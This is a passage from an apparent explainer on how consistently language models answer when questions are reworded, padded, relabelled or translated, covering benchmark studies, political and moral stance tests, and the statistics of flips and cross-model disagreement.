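The models rank differently if we count only the questions each one first got right. By majority vote, LLaMA-3.1 8B lost 3 of its 10 right answers (30%), GPT-4.1-mini lost 16.6% and GPT-4.1 lost 11.3%. GPT-4.1 had the highest mismatch rate of the three but kept the largest share of its right answers.

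A model that can't decline to answer will still almost never flip if it picks the same option number nearly every time. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, each with five rewordings by GPT-4o mini. Six of the models, including Falcon 7B and two versions of Bloom, scored almost the same as one another on each benchmark. On the reading test RACE, all six scored 22% or 23%, while random guessing on its 11,949 questions would almost certainly have scored between 24% and 26%. Most likely, all six picked the same option number nearly every time, so their scores reflected how often the right answer was in that position.

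This may help explain why consistency and accuracy were related in opposite ways for small and large models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). The second result is partly arithmetic, since a model that gets 90% of the answers right on each wording can't change many of them between wordings. A small model that gets about 25% right has no such limit, and may always choose the first option or change its choice with every wording.

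### Does one right answer reveal hidden knowledge?

GPT-4.1 got about a quarter of the TruthfulQA questions wrong in their original wording. It answered 44.8% of those correctly in at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it when the question is worded in a certain way. They define a model's *latent* capability as the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one wording.

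Guessing can produce the same pattern. Imagine a test of 100 four-option questions with six wordings each. A model knows 60 of the answers and picks an option at random for the other 40, separately for each wording. On any single wording, its expected score is

$$60 + 40 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 70$$

The chance that at least one of six guesses is right is $1 - (3/4)^6$, or 82%. The number of questions with at least one right answer is therefore about

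$$60 + 40 \times 0.82 \approx 93$$

Of the 30 questions missed on the original wording, 76% would get a right answer on at least one of the other five wordings, since $1 - (3/4)^5 = 0.76$. A researcher could conclude that the model has hidden knowledge of 23 more answers, when it knows fewer than its score of 70 suggests. The share of questions answered correctly on every wording is much closer to what the model knows here, because the chance of six lucky guesses in a row is only 1 in 4,096. Real guesses are less independent than this, because a model with a preferred option will often guess the same way on several wordings, so fewer of the missed questions would get a lucky right answer on another wording.

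Faghih and colleagues defend their interpretation by pointing out that their models wrote free answers. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city has thousands to choose from, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. This rules out blind guessing, but a model may have narrowed the possibilities. For example, it might have narrowed the opening date of a little-known bridge to five years, including the right one. If it picks one of the five at random for each wording, at least one of nine wordings will produce the right year 87% of the time. Narrowing the answer to five years takes some knowledge, but not knowledge of which year is right.

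Grading errors have a similar effect. If graders wrongly accept 1% of wrong answers, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of nine wrong answers to a question will be marked right.

If a model missed a question only because of its wording, it should answer correctly under most other wordings. Given rewordings of the SimpleQA questions it had first missed, GPT-4.1 answered 20.4% correctly at least once, but the majority vote was right on only 7.2%. Wording could still be the cause, because the right answer may have come up more often than any single wrong one. Counting each distinct answer would show whether it did. Sending the original wording the same number of times, with random sampling switched on, would show whether rewording produced more right answers than repetition alone.

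The study also tested a practical use of the idea by having each model write several rewordings of a SimpleQA question, then answer with all of them in view. The share of right answers rose in six of the seven models tested, which the authors describe as partly recovering the latent knowledge. But for most models, wrong answers rose much more.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
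|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% |

GPT-3.5 gained 3 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. The change was mainly that it stopped declining to answer, and the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, and its improvement was 2.4 points.

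### Model size and written reasoning

The six sizes of Qwen-3 can run with or without *reasoning*, the long working a model writes before its answer. Faghih and colleagues found that, on average over the four benchmarks, larger models were more consistent and reasoning made models more consistent. The separate mismatch rates, without and with reasoning, are less uniform.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
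|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
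| 32 billion | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Reasoning reduced mismatches at every model size on three of the benchmarks, but increased them at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. Reasoning can correct an arithmetic error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Without reasoning, the smallest model seemed consistent on SimpleQA because it declined 90% of the questions. With reasoning, it declined only 38% and answered 61% incorrectly, so it had many more chances to switch between answering and declining. The comparison is imperfect because fewer SimpleQA questions had usable grades with reasoning (865 against 1,106 for the smallest model).

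### Lower scores in much the same order

Benchmarks are mostly used to rank models, and flips may not change a ranking if they affect all the models similarly. To check this, Lunardi and colleagues randomly chose one wording of each question, scored every model on the resulting test, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the original score was above this range for 28 of the 34 models, inside it for 5 and below it for 1. If the original wording had no special advantage, we would expect only about a quarter of the models to have original scores above the range.

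These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. With thousands of questions the range is narrow, so even a small drop puts the original score above it. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions during training. Fewer models lost accuracy on newer benchmarks, which would fit this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorised wordings can't be the whole explanation, because models also correct some wrong answers when the wording changes. Faulty rewordings could also lower scores, and Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked theirs by hand.

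The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. At 0.9, about 28 of the 561 pairs of models would swap places. The order was stable partly because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 24% to 87%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about two models a point apart, which is often the comparison a buyer cares about. Each model's position also came from the median of 1,000 mixed tests, which smooths out the effect of any one wording.

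Romanou and colleagues compared eight models and found that a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This apparently opposite result is compatible with a high tau, because one swap between neighbours is enough to alter a ranking. Typos and padding also lowered most models' scores far more than rewording did. The worst of three kinds of rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points over six benchmarks and Qwen 32B's by 0.49 points. GPT-5 was an exception, losing 5.66 points, though it ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and the researchers note that it may have made some questions easier by standardising their language.

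Rankings by steadiness may be more fragile than rankings by accuracy. *FormInv* (2026) ranked nine models by how often they failed on each of several kinds of reworded mathematical questions. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first place and Claude Sonnet came seventh. When it replaced a term with its definition, Claude Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. The rank correlation (tau) between pairs of rewording types ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. The most extreme reversals involved groups of only 24 and 26 items, where a few answers can move a model several places.

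### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Maryland study date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer ones, but they put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question instead of rewording it. They ran each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. They compared the share of right answers in the two sets of runs, then subtracted the difference that random sampling alone would cause. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

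| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy (points) | Average change per question, in either direction (points) | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
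| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Gains and losses nearly cancelled for several of these models too. The method averages each question's results over the ten texts, so a text that helped can offset one that hurt, and the true effect of a single text may be larger. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but changed about twice as much. Zhang and colleagues also found an example of the limit at low accuracy. GPT-4.1 changed by only 1.0 point per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but it originally got only 3.8% of them right.

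Reasoning again reduced the problem but did not remove it. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low made the model much steadier, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the drop on the worst-affected questions. When GPT-4.1 had to write out its steps, its average change fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 3.1 to 1.7 on SimpleQA's factual questions.

Training that improves accuracy can also make a model less consistent when a question is reworded. Zhang and colleagues compared two small models before and after the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 73.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 58.5% to 78.5% for Gemma 4 12B. The average change per question also rose, from 3.7 to 6.3 points for Qwen and from 6.7 to 8.4 for Gemma.

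## How does a flip rate relate to disagreement between models?

Suppose the forum's owner tries two models on the honey post. Model A answers yes and model B answers no. The two may lean toward different answers, in which case another wording probably won't make them agree. Or one or both may be unstable, and a different wording might have produced the same verdict from each. One answer from each model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

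The squared-difference result for two wordings also works for two models. Suppose A answers yes to 90% of all reasonable wordings of the question and B to 20%. If the owner draws one wording at random for A and another for B, the chance that their verdicts differ is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

Two random wordings get different answers from A 18% of the time and from B 32% of the time, so the mean flip rate is 25%. The remaining 49% is the square of 0.7, the difference between the yes-rates. For yes-rates $p$ and $q$,

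$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement}} = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{mean flip rate}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{difference in lean}}$$

For a whole benchmark, each term is an average over the items.

The last term can't be negative, so the disagreement rate between two models is at least the mean of their flip rates. Two models that each flip 20% of the time will disagree on at least 20% of items, even if they favour the same answer on every one. The mean flip rate doesn't set an upper limit, because two models that never flip can disagree on every item.

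A disagreement rate of 50% could therefore mean several things. Both models might say yes to half the wordings of every item, so their mean flip rate is 50% and their leans are identical. One model might always say yes while the other says yes to half the wordings of each item, in which case flipping and the difference in leans each contribute 25 percentage points. Or the models might never flip but give opposite verdicts on half the items. The owner has to put at least two wordings of each item to each model to distinguish these cases.

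### When both models get the same wording

The calculation assumes that the owner draws the wordings for A and B independently. Most studies give both models the same prompt, and the two may react to it alike. If $C$ is the covariance between their answers across wordings (counting yes as 1 and no as 0), disagreement on identical prompts is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2C$$

$C$ is positive when the wordings that get a yes from one model tend to get a yes from the other. The leans of A and B are so far apart that $C$ can only move their disagreement between 70% and 90%. If two models each say yes to half the wordings, their disagreement can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on $C$.

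Suppose two models both say yes to every question that begins "Does this post contain" and no to every question that begins "Is there". A researcher who gives both models the same prompt would find that they always agree. But two moderators who each use a different one of these models and write their own questions could get opposite verdicts half the time.

### Stable or unstable, in agreement or not

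This kind of analysis is mainly used for questions with no agreed answer, since we can't choose between models by accuracy there. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 contested issues, using three wordings of each. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The majority of the three answers counted as the model's stance. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (19%), the model gave the opposite stance on at least one wording.

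Their results include all four combinations of stable or unstable models that agree or disagree.

| Pattern | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, agree | All nine models called the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in the Gulf to an employer, abusive on every wording. | The verdict doesn't depend on these wordings or on the choice among these models. |
| Stable, disagree | On whether China is violating human rights in Xinjiang, DeepSeek took China's side on every wording and the other eight never did. | The models lean different ways, and the choice of model decides the answer. |
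| Unstable, agree | On Kashmir, eight models favoured India by majority, but seven of them took the opposite stance on one wording. | The majorities match, but a user with one wording can't count on getting the majority answer. |
| Unstable, disagree | On the Kuril Islands, Mistral and DeepSeek favoured Russia while Grok and Llama favoured Japan, and all four flipped. | Three wordings are too few to show that the models lean different ways. |

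The agreement on Kashmir is weaker than it looks. If two models each favour India on two thirds of wordings, they will give different answers 44% of the time when each gets an independently drawn wording. On Xinjiang, by contrast, the disagreement would remain whichever of the three wordings each model was given. If a question like that has a right answer, at least one side is wrong, but the stability of the answers doesn't show which.

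Some of the flips may have causes other than the wording. The models answered each wording once, at temperature 0.9, so random sampling contributed to the flips. Llama 3 8B extracted the stances from the replies, and it was right on 58 of the 60 that people checked. If every misreading reversed a stance, this error rate would produce a false flip in about 10% of the combinations, which is half the observed flip rate.

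### Why agreement need not mean truth

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and their shared verdict is right only 80% of the time, the same as one model's verdict alone.

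Real models fall in between. Judges from the same company gave related results in Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, and models from different companies also learn from overlapping text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of similarity in language models' open-ended writing, gives an example in which models were asked for a metaphor about time and every reply described time as a river. There is no correct metaphor for time, so the agreement can only come from what the models have in common.

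*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of moral judgements, found the same kind of agreement on harder questions. The survey, named MoralChoice, gave 28 models 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better and 680 ambiguous ones in which neither was. Each question had six forms, made by combining three templates with two orders of the options. The models answered each form of an ambiguous scenario ten times at temperature 1.

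On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were undecided, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1 and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely shared them. The correlation between any two of the four was at least 0.75, while none correlated above 0.28 with any model in a group of mostly open-source models. For example, all four favoured refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the models acquired these preferences when their developers trained them to match human preferences. The survey didn't test this, but the explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that the companies separately discovered the right answers, because the scenarios were chosen to have no right answer.

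MoralChoice also measured whether a model is undecided within one wording or changes between wordings. It used *entropy*, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. If $p_z$ is the model's distribution of answers to form $z$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all forms, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{mean of } H(p_z)}_{\text{uncertainty within a form}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } KL(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{inconsistency between forms}}$$

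$KL$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time to one wording and 10% to another. Its answers have an overall entropy of 1 bit, with 0.47 bits coming from variation within each wording and 0.53 from the difference between the wordings. A model that says yes half the time to both wordings also has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from variation within each wording.

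Some of the smallest models looked equally undecided on the clear scenarios, but for opposite reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were confident on each question form, but their answers changed between forms. Google's flan-T5-small and two small BLOOMZ models were consistent across forms but unsure on all of them.

### Two hundred opinion questions

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) measured how stable each model's answers were under rewording and how much the models disagreed with each other on the same items. GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education, with five rewordings of each. One of the two researchers checked the rewordings and corrected about 7% of them. Five models then answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0.

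The *consistency rate* is the share of a question's reworded versions that get the majority answer, averaged over questions. The study also calculated a 95% interval for this rate, Cohen's kappa between each model's answers to the original and reworded questions, and the share of prompts on which each pair of models gave the same answer.

| Model | Consistency rate | Kappa with its own answers | Agreement with other models |
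|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | about 91% | 0.638 | about 70% with most |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–91% | 0.642 | 77–79% with GPT-3.5 and Llama |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 90% | 0.665 | 33–48% with all the others |
| Llama 3 70B | lower | 0.312 | 92.9% with GPT-3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | lower | 0.307 | 92.9% with Llama |

A model can have a consistency rate of 90% and still flip on many questions. If one rewording in five gets a different answer, the question still counts as 80% consistent. So at Claude's rate of 90%, up to half the questions could have had an answer that differed from the rest. Its pairwise flip rate must have been between 13% and 20%.

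Claude's instability can't explain how often it differed from the other models. If Claude and Gemini had the same majority answer on every question, they could disagree only on prompts where one of them departed from its majority. Each did so on about 10% of prompts, so they would disagree on at most 20%. They disagreed on at least 52%, so their majority answers must have differed on roughly a third of the questions or more. The same holds for Claude and DeepSeek.

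Alhetelah and Ahmad infer that Claude uses a substantially different decision strategy. But they don't report how often each model gave each answer, so Claude may have taken the opposite side or may have chosen "Neither" more often.

The low kappas for Llama and GPT-3.5 suggest that each model repeated one answer across most questions. For example, if 85% of GPT-3.5's answers stayed the same after rewording, a kappa of 0.31 would imply a chance agreement of 78%, the level expected if it gave one answer to about 88% of the questions. That would also help explain why these two models agreed so often.

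The study concludes that alignment and reasoning methods affect stability more than model size does. A comparison of five models can't establish this, because the models differ in many ways at once and only Llama's size is public.

### Do different models flip on the same items?

Llama and GPT-3.5 disagreed on only 7.1% of identical prompts. Each had a consistency rate below about 90%, so it must have given different answers to two different wordings of a question at least 13% of the time. If each model had received its own independently drawn wording, the two would have disagreed at least that often. Their disagreement on identical prompts was lower, so many of the rewordings must have changed both models' answers in the same way.

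When several models flip on the same question, the rewording may be responsible. One question asks whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students", and a rewording asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone could oppose the first and accept the second, for example by favouring grants for poorer students. A difference in meaning like this can make several models flip at once, and it would be wrong to count that as a fault in the models.

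In Alali and colleagues' results, models also flip on the same issues more often than expected by chance. Five of the 24 issues account for 26 of the 42 flips, and seven issues have none. There are 64 cases in which a pair of models flipped on the same issue, compared with about 31 expected if each model's flips had fallen on random issues. Without Kashmir, on which eight of the nine models flipped, there are 36 such cases, compared with an expected 21.

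Zhang and colleagues found almost no such overlap when they put made-up words before questions with right answers. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy on each MMLU-Pro question was 0.00. About 17% of the questions in one model's worst-affected tenth were also in another's, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy was no more likely to change on questions that other models flagged as ambiguous. A model's own uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change (a correlation of 0.21), but not in which direction.

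These findings are consistent if flips happen mainly on near-boundary items, where a model is close to undecided. Which knowledge questions are near the boundary depends on what a particular model has learned. In a political dispute, the arguments on each side may be balanced enough to leave many models undecided. Rewording can also change what a question means, while a string of made-up words has no meaning to change. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of item and both kinds of change.

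### Political positions under forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested whether the Political Compass Test, a popular political questionnaire, gives language models a stable score. The test has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They introduced the propositions in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". Across these wordings, at temperature 0, Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions (23%) and GPT-3.5 on 23 (37%).

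Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions in 2020.

Many models would not have chosen a side without pressure. The prompt in this experiment said that the user would lose their job if the model didn't pick an option. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models tested gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the fourth gave one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies from ten models and found that 95% stressed that the model can't hold opinions, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. If a model would otherwise set out both sides, a flip under a forced choice is poor evidence that it has changed its position.

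Later work confirms that rewording matters but shows that it doesn't always change a model's overall position. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies using voting-advice statements and the World Values Survey, in which larger models were generally steadier but rewording still affected all of them. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes flipped when the motions were reworded, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the overall political patterns remained. GPT-3.5 was unstable on the Political Compass but stable on these motions, so a flip rate from one set of political questions may not apply to another.

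A model's overall position can hold steady when its answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. It found no reliable net shift in four models, which doesn't rule out flips on individual dilemmas. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official English wording of the Political Compass with a reworded version. Average answers to the 62 propositions correlated at 0.92 between the two versions, so the propositions that models favoured most were mostly the same in both, though some answers could still have crossed from agreement to disagreement.

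### Moral dilemmas with new labels

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto that compared models' moral preferences with people's. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies. The options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2".

Oh and Demberg found a fault in the original scenarios. The option labelled "Case 1" favoured the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, and it also favoured pets over humans and old people over young. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore seem to have all these preferences. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

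They then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on 50,000 dilemmas. The changes included swapping the labels or the order of the options, adding separator marks and asking which case was better "for you". They also ran a control in which one option killed people and the other spared them.

| Model | Changed answers, "Case" labels | Changed answers, A/B labels | Same answer on all 16 versions | Right on all 16 versions of the control |
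|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% | 64.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99% accuracy on the control with "Case" labels and 94% with A/B labels, so its flips on the dilemmas can't come mainly from misunderstanding the task. The smaller models often failed the control too.

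The models ran at temperature 0.6, so their answers could vary even when the prompt stayed the same, and the experiment did not measure how often this happened. For Llama 3.1 70B, four unrelated changes (two kinds of separator, a question mark, and an instruction not to begin with "I") each altered between 10.9% and 11.7% of answers. These rates are so similar that much of the change probably would have occurred if the original prompt had been repeated. Swapping the order of the options altered 19.3% of answers, and swapping only their labels altered 36.7%, so these two changes probably had an effect beyond that variation.

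Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. A further test in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* suggests a narrower conclusion for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, because its flip rate varied widely with the attribute being tested. The test used about 1,000 pairs of options for each of six attributes, and the options in each pair differed only in that attribute. It counted a flip unless the model gave the same answer to three versions of the prompt, so random guessing would give a flip rate of 75%. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of choices between humans and pets and 22% of choices between more and fewer lives, but on 59% of choices by age and 70% of choices by gender.

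If a model has no preference between saving a man and saving a woman but is forced to name one, its answer may depend on the label or the order of the options. An even-handed model that wasn't allowed to decline should behave roughly this way, flipping when the options differ in gender but not when they differ in the number of lives saved. These flips are a good reason not to report that the model prefers men or women, but they don't show that it can't reason about morality.

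### What a flip on a contested question may mean

The model may have no settled view, so its verdict depends on incidental features of the prompt. Or it may be responding consistently to the arguments on each side, which are nearly balanced. Adding a relevant reason to one side helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose a model is evenly split between saving two groups of three people. Adding a fourth person to one group should make the model reliably choose that group if it was weighing the arguments, but would make little difference if it was just choosing the first option.

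*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) shows how irrelevant text can flip near ties in models that handle both images and text. The text changed the margin between yes and no from $m$ to roughly $am + b$, so a yes stayed a yes only if $m$ was greater than $-b/a$. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = -1$, for example, a margin of 1 becomes −0.2 and the answer flips, while a margin of 3 falls to 1.4 and the answer stays the same. As this predicts, the flip rate was highest among items with small margins.

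A flip may also be a reasonable response to a difference in meaning. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's rewordings asks whether college should be "free for everyone", and another asks whether it should be publicly funded "for all citizens". A model that says yes only to the second may be excluding foreign students.

The remaining possibility is that the test itself causes the flips, for example because the model prefers one label or is forced to choose. If the flips disappear when the researcher balances the labels or lets the model decline, the test was causing them. Different methods of extracting a stance can also give different results. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared three methods on 2,000 political cases with Gemma 3 12B and concluded that such differences don't necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable.

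Scherrer and colleagues' two measures help narrow down why a model flips. A model whose answers are split within every wording is probably near a tie or has no view. If it is confident on each wording but its verdict changes between them, the answer depends on the wording, and the researcher should look for a difference in meaning or an artefact.

### People who change their answers

Oh and Demberg contrast models with people, whose values they expect to withstand small changes of wording because those values reflect deeply held beliefs. Survey research suggests that people are less consistent than this. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers to the same political questions. On some issues, answers four years apart were about as closely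 related as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many had no real opinion and answered almost at random.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue, and that their answer depends on which of these come to mind during the interview. An unstable answer can therefore come from ambivalence rather than indifference. The two accounts resemble the first two readings of a model's flip, that the model has no settled view and that it is nearly tied between two answers.

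The comparison is limited because Converse's respondents heard the same questions again, so the equivalent for a model is the repeat flip rate, not the flip rate under rewording. The respondents also lived through two years of events between interviews and may have remembered their earlier answers. A fixed version of a model, queried afresh each time, isn't affected by intervening events or earlier answers, so a researcher can repeat a question hundreds of times without allowing for a real change of mind.

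Experiments on question wording usually give each version to a different group of people, so they measure the net shift between groups and can't count how many individuals would have flipped. If 60% of one group and 55% of another say yes, comparing that 5-point shift with a model's flip rate of 20% doesn't show that the model is four times as sensitive as people.

Models also react to changes that people tend to ignore. Oh and Demberg cite work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typos and randomly altered letters significantly changed models' survey answers. How firm a model's opinion appears also depends partly on the temperature setting, which has no equivalent in people.

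## What changes when the question is translated?

Suppose the health forum opens a Chinese section, and the moderator translates the honey post to see whether the model treats both sections alike. The model answers yes in English and no in Chinese. The moderator's earlier rewording of the question in English left the post unchanged, but translation changes every word the model reads, and the model may also have reasoned in another language before it answered.

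### Errors, ability and associations

When a model's judgement changes after translation, the translation may have changed the case. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, used a small translation model to turn 100 invented disaster reports from English into 29 languages, then asked Llama 3.2 1B how urgent each one was. One report contains a warning about strong winds and a request for help trimming trees, but the Marathi version leaves out the request. Llama rated the English report High and the Marathi one Medium, and Medium may be right for the Marathi text. In another report, the Chinese for "major gas leak" can also mean a leak of the atmosphere, and the rating fell from Critical to Medium.

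Even with a perfect translation, a model may be less accurate in one language than in another. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola asked 11 open-weight models factual questions in six languages. Qwen3 235B answered 47.0% correctly in English and 32.9% in Japanese. By the accuracy arithmetic given earlier, at least 14% of its answers must switch between right and wrong when the language changes. The smallest Qwen3 model did better in Chinese (36.4%) than in English (28.4%). Another language model graded all the answers, so uneven grading across languages may account for part of these gaps.

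Translation can also change a phrase's associations. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had a model translate Reddit posts into natural, colloquial Chinese. In one translation, a woman who "lives at home" became one who "lies flat" at home, which is Chinese slang for giving up on effort. The facts are much the same, but a reader of the Chinese version will probably think less of her.

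Two wordings in the same language can get different verdicts, so some flips between languages are not caused by the change of language. A researcher needs several wordings in each language to tell how much translation adds to the flip rate, just as they would when comparing two models.

Campese and Lauriola used several wordings in each language, but they measured how similar the answers were in meaning and didn't count flips between languages. More accurate models tended to give more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.644 in English and 0.393 across all six languages. With only 11 models, the second figure could easily be due to chance.

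### Story language and reasoning language

When a model writes out its reasoning, switching from an all-English run to an all-Chinese one changes the language of both the case and the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations to find out how much each contributes.

The researchers used 847 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese dilemmas into English. Each model had to decide whether the writer had acted wrongly. To set the reasoning language, the researchers told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. Nine models completed all four combinations of question language and reasoning language.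 Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

The verdict flipped between the all-English and all-Chinese runs on 16.2% of stories for GLM-4.6 and 36.5% for Ernie 4.5. The other seven models were in between. Each figure is the higher of the model's rates on the two collections. The results for the Reddit posts are below.

| Model | Writers condemned, English → Chinese | Flips | Became more lenient | Became harsher |
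|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 54.9% → 30.9% | 36.5% | 30% | 6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.1% → 24.1% | 23.4% | 18% | 5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 27.5% → 21.5% | 22.6% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 33.0% → 28.8% | 21.0% | 13% | 8% |
| Magistral Medium | 46.3% → 38.5% | 19.7% | 14% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% → 31.3% | 17.4% | 15% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% → 28.8% | 16.9% | 11% | 6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35.3% → 40.9% | 16.2% | 5% | 11% |
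| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% → 44.8% | 15.6% | 7% | 9% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others, because the two kinds of flip add up to the flip rate and their difference is the net shift. The values in these columns are approximate because unreadable replies make the sets of stories slightly different.

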